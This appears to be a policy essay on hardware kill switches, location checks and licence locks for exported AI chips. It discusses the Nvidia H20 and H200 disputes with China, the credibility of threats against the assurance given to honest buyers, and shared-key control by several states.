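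A threat to disable equipment is not believable when carrying it out would hurt the holder too much. Schelling's remedy was to arrange in advance for the threat to be carried out automatically. Relocation locks do this by disabling a machine tool when it is moved, and the Russian supplier Dalkos believed the threat enough to turn customers away. A stop command, by contrast, works only if the holder decides to send it each time.

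GPS is a good test of the third belief. President Clinton ended the deliberate degradation of the civilian signal in May 2000, and in 2007 the government announced that its next generation of satellites would not have the feature. Removing the ability is the strongest assurance a holder can give, but the European Union still built its own system, Galileo, partly because it did not want to depend on satellites run by the US military. A government that wants a lock on AI chips can't give that assurance without giving up the lock, so it can only promise restraint. The limits on Ukraine's Starshield terminals in October 2026 showed how little users can rely on restraint when nobody will say who gave the order.

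Making the threat of disablement more credible often weakens the assurance that honest customers will be left alone. A licence that expires automatically frightens a smuggler because the switch holder doesn't have to act, but the holder can disable an honest customer's product just as easily.

Suppose a locked American chip is worth *V* over its life, the best unlocked alternative is worth *W*, and the American chip has a probability *p* of wrongly stopping, which would cause an extra loss *L*. If a stopped chip is worth nothing, the buyer should prefer the American chip when (1 − *p*)*V* − *pL* > *W*, or *p* < (*V* − *W*)/(*V* + *L*). With invented figures of 100 for *V*, 60 for *W* and 50 for *L*, the buyer would accept a risk of up to about 27%. If the rival chip improved until it was worth 90, the buyer would accept less than 7%. Nvidia may therefore lose sales once Huawei has nearly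 caught up, even if customers tolerate the lock while Nvidia is far ahead.

### Chokepoints

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, explains why governments want such controls. Global networks tend to run through a few hubs, and a state with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). Location checks on AI chips would give the United States the first power, and remote disablement would give it the second.

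One of their main examples is SWIFT, the Belgian service that carries payment messages between the world's banks. In 2012, under American pressure, the European Union made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks. The banks regained access in 2016 after Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme. The United States left that agreement in 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was complying. SWIFT then suspended Iranian banks again, against the EU's wishes, because it feared American sanctions. In Schelling's terms, the threat was credible but the assurance failed, because Iran had met the condition and lost its access anyway.

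Britain, France and Germany set up a company called INSTEX in 2019 so that European firms could trade with Iran without using dollars. It completed one transaction and closed in 2023. Three large allied governments could not build a way round an American chokepoint they disliked. China is better placed to get round American control of AI chips, because it already has Huawei and its officials can tell companies what to buy.

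### The H20 dispute

The clearest evidence of how a foreign government reacts to a possible switch concerns Nvidia's H20 chip, which Washington cleared for sale to China again in mid-July 2025. On July 21 China's Ministry of State Security warned on social media that foreign chips might contain backdoors, hidden access that would let makers control a device by sending it a signal. It advised people in sensitive jobs to use Chinese chips. Two days later the White House published an AI Action Plan that recommended exploring location checks on advanced chips.

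On July 31 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the H20 chip's "vulnerabilities and backdoors". Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the notice. The CAC cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features on exported chips, and said that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's location and "remote shutdown" technologies were mature. The Chinese notice treated the security problems as established, but the state news agency's English report, in China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), described them only as alleged.

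The CAC offered no evidence that the H20 contained a switch. It based its case on a bill that Congress had not passed and on American statements about what would be possible. It also grouped location checks with remote shutdown, although American supporters of the bill distinguish between the two.

A summons carries no penalty, and the laws that the CAC cited allow fines of only about 500,000 yuan (some $70,000) for a company. Geopolitechs saw a bigger danger in the formal review that might follow. The CAC had opened such a review of the American memory maker Micron on March 31, 2023, and Micron failed it seven weeks later. Operators of critical infrastructure had to drop Micron's products, and many other companies became wary of them.

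Nvidia replied the same day that its chips had no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them", according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. The following week it published a longer statement in English and Chinese, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* noted. In that statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia addressed Washington as much as Beijing. It said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" and asked policymakers to stop proposing them.

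H20 sales fell sharply despite the denial. In August 2025 Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had urged companies to avoid the chip, especially for government work, and Nvidia told some suppliers to pause production. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in April, but only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October. Colette Kress, its finance chief, blamed geopolitics and Chinese competition for the missing orders.

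### Two permissions for the H200

The pattern repeated with the H200, a better chip. After the United States began to consider licences for it in January 2026, each chip needed permission from both Washington and Beijing, and Beijing was slower to give it.

By May, Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. In July, Chinese officials were reportedly willing to admit fewer than 200,000 H200s for training AI models, and wanted companies to run the models on Chinese processors. The first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of the chips Washington allowed each company, thought to be up to 100,000, had to stay outside the mainland.

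By early November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to two anonymous people cited in a Reuters report that AsiaOne published as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). That is more than twice the number of chips that Epoch AI thinks smugglers moved to China in 2025. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Kress said on November 17 that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. At a guessed price of $25,000 each, that would be about 96,000 chips, so most of the pile must have come from other quarters if the 600,000 figure is right. Kress also said that Nvidia had stopped shipping these chips and gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

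Chinese companies spent so much on Nvidia chips that they can hardly have expected Washington to turn them off. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the unofficial market, three times its price a year earlier. Reuters also reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of a less powerful Nvidia card, at a total list price of over $35 billion.

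The reluctance came from the government, whose motives are hard to separate. Officials might ration American chips because they feared a shutdown or because they wanted to guarantee Huawei a market. The preference for Chinese processors to run models fits both motives. A shutdown during training would delay a project, while a shutdown of running models would cut off services the public uses every day. Whatever officials believed, the American proposals gave them a public reason to refuse the chips. Nvidia lost sales as a result, although nobody has shown that its chips contain such a switch.

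### The case against built-in switches

Nvidia makes the security objection most forcefully, calling a kill switch "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Anyone who took control of the switch could stop every chip that responded to it. An accident could also stop them all. In July 2024 one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Nvidia says its chips are used in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. Most proposals would cover only advanced data-centre chips, so a scanner would be safe, but a hospital that rented computing power from a data centre would still be at risk.

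Part of this objection applies only to secret controls. Nvidia attacks features that could disable a chip without the user's "knowledge and consent". The owner would request Petrie's licences and so would know about them, and Petrie and colleagues want the design of their guarantee processor to be fully open so that every party can check it.

Openness doesn't remove the single point of failure, because the authority could still lose its signing key. Nvidia already holds a similar key, since its data-centre chips accept only firmware that the company has signed. Someone who stole that key could write an update that ruined the chips, but the owner would have to install it. A chip that needs a licence, by contrast, stops when its owner does nothing. Good key storage can reduce this new danger but not remove it.

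Nvidia accepts optional software controls that the user runs, such as the feature that finds a lost phone. It rejects hardware switches, which it compares to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool fit the company's standard for acceptable controls while it was optional. When Nvidia announced the tool in December 2025, it would not tell Reuters whether the tool could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

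A year later the tool was compulsory for foreign companies that rent out chips, and Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told senators that the company had developed it "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling". The tool cannot shut down a chip, but buyers who worry that a location check could become an off switch have seen an optional management tool become a mandatory export control.

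Supporters reply that verification would increase sales. In June 2026, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis told congressional leaders in a letter that reliable checks would speed up export approvals, open new markets and lead to larger contracts. The companies develop location technology and said they would benefit, according to Sputnik, a Russian state outlet that summarised an NBC report on the letter. The semiconductor industry's trade group, which expects the bill to reduce exports, also has money at stake.

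The H20 dispute supports the trade group's position on China, since Beijing treated even a proposal for location checks as a threat. It is weaker evidence about Malaysia or the Gulf states, which want American chips and have much less access to alternatives. Many buyers there would probably accept checks in exchange for faster licences. There is no comparable evidence that they would accept a kill switch. Several governments choosing fighter jets in 2025 hesitated over the F-35 merely because of the dependence on American support, and the Chip Security Act's clause on kill switches would not bind a later Congress.

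### One holder

The maker is the obvious candidate to hold a switch. It knows every chip it has sold, already runs the software that communicates with them, and could correct a wrongful stop quickly. Its weak point is its judgement of its own customers. Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026) reports contracts worth $13.3 billion involving the chip-rental company Megaspeed. Huang testified, "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China." If that is true, Nvidia would have left Megaspeed's chips running however well its switch worked.

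Nvidia has since created the post of chief compliance officer and a board committee on export controls. These may make the company quicker to suspect a customer, but senators were not satisfied. Tim Scott, who chaired the hearing, asked whether companies could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

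Foreign customers have the opposite worry, that Nvidia would obey Washington too readily. Huang gave them grounds for it when he said that the US government sets policy and that Nvidia's job is to comply fully. In practice, the US government could take control of a switch held by an American company whenever it wanted.

The government could hold the switch openly, through BIS. Courts and Congress can question an agency in ways they can't question a company. Congress could also write the assurance into law by listing the only grounds for refusing a licence, requiring notice and giving owners an appeal. But BIS is exposed to pressure. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees it, pushed staff to speed up approvals of H200 sales to China, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Officials who hurry to approve a sale may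 be reluctant to disable the chips afterwards.

The White House is also close to the company it would be regulating. Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, report that President Trump telephoned Huang twice while Huang was briefly out of his job, and that Vice President Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return. The same Senate committee has authorised a subpoena for Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on December 17. A smuggler might conclude from this that a well-connected customer would be safe, and an honest buyer might conclude that it could lose its data centre if it quarrelled with the president.

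### Two keys

Giving an ally a share in the decision would reassure buyers. Britain and the United States shared control in this way from 1959 to 1963, when the Royal Air Force operated 60 American Thor nuclear missiles at British bases. A launch needed both a British officer's key and an American officer's key, so either government could prevent it.

A similar arrangement for chips in Malaysia might require both governments to agree before anyone cut off a data centre there. This would give Malaysian companies some protection against a sudden change of policy in Washington, but it would also protect dishonest companies with friends in the Malaysian government. American officials would therefore be weakening the threat to strengthen the assurance. They would have to decide country by country whether that was worth it, and would be least willing in the smuggling hubs, where the control matters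 most.

The same choice arises with the machines that make chips. If ASML needed a Dutch licence as well as an American one to stop a foreign factory's machines, the Chinese or Korean owners could also try to persuade the Dutch government to protect them by refusing the licence.

### Control by several states

In the design by Petrie and colleagues, anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states could set the rules that a guarantee processor enforces. States could, for example, require several governments to approve any very large training run, or use the processors only to prove to each other that they were keeping to a limit. Every party would inspect the design and monitor the factories that build the processors.

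This changes who can threaten whom. Under an American export lock, the United States can threaten to shut the chips off, and everyone else needs assurance against it. If the United States and China both ran their AI on such chips, both would be subject to the rules and have a say in them, and neither could cut off the other without the consent of third parties.

Cryptographers already have tools for shared control. Under a threshold signature scheme, five parties can each hold a share of a key, and a valid signature needs some minimum number of them, such as three. Choosing that minimum has opposite effects on the two kinds of lock:

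| Signatures needed, of five | Parties who can stop the chips by refusing to renew a licence | Parties who must agree to send a stop command |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | Any 1 | All 5 |

Requiring unanimity is the most dangerous choice for a permission lock, which lets chips run only with signed approval, because any single member could stop every chip in the world by withholding its signature. Diplomats tend to regard unanimity as safe because no member can then act alone, but that is true only when the signatures are needed to issue a stop command.

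Sharing a key need not delay routine renewals. Suppose each holder fails to sign in time on 5% of occasions. A single authority would miss one renewal in 20. If signatures from any three of five holders were enough, a renewal would fail about once in 860 times, because at least three holders would have to fail at once. If all five had to sign, 23% of renewals would fail. These figures assume the holders fail independently, which stops being true if a war or a political quarrel divides them.

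ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet addresses, guards a master key that lets computers check that a website's address is genuine. Volunteers from several countries help to control it, and at least three of the seven assigned to a site must take part before anyone can use the key there. They normally meet every three months to approve the next batch of signatures. When the pandemic made travel difficult in April 2020, they approved nine months' worth in one session. To keep the system running, they gave up the chance to refuse for the next nine months. A licensing authority for chips would be tempted to do the same whenever its members found it hard to meet.

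ICANN's volunteers rarely have important disagreements, but states would. The technical proposals describe how a chip could check a group's decision, but no governments have agreed on who would belong to the group, how it would vote, what would happen in a deadlock, or how it would replace the keys of a member that left. Governments would also need a rule for a member caught opening its own chips.

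Ansari describes several plans for international bodies that would rely on such controls, including a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and a "Global Compute Pause Button" with licences and chip registries. He finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least developed. Building and widely deploying them may take about as long as a few companies remain the only makers of advanced chips. After that, it would be much harder to get a lock into every chip.

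The biggest drawback of shared control is delay. A group that meets every month could handle export cases, because a smuggled chip does little harm in a few extra weeks, but it would be too slow for an emergency such as a dangerous AI model already running. In Petrie and colleagues' design, whoever sets the rules could shorten the interval between compulsory updates, which might normally be three months. But the chips would receive the new interval through an update, so the change could take up to three months to reach all of them. States that wanted to be able to act within days would have to agree on the short interval in advance and accept the extra wrongful stops in the meantime.
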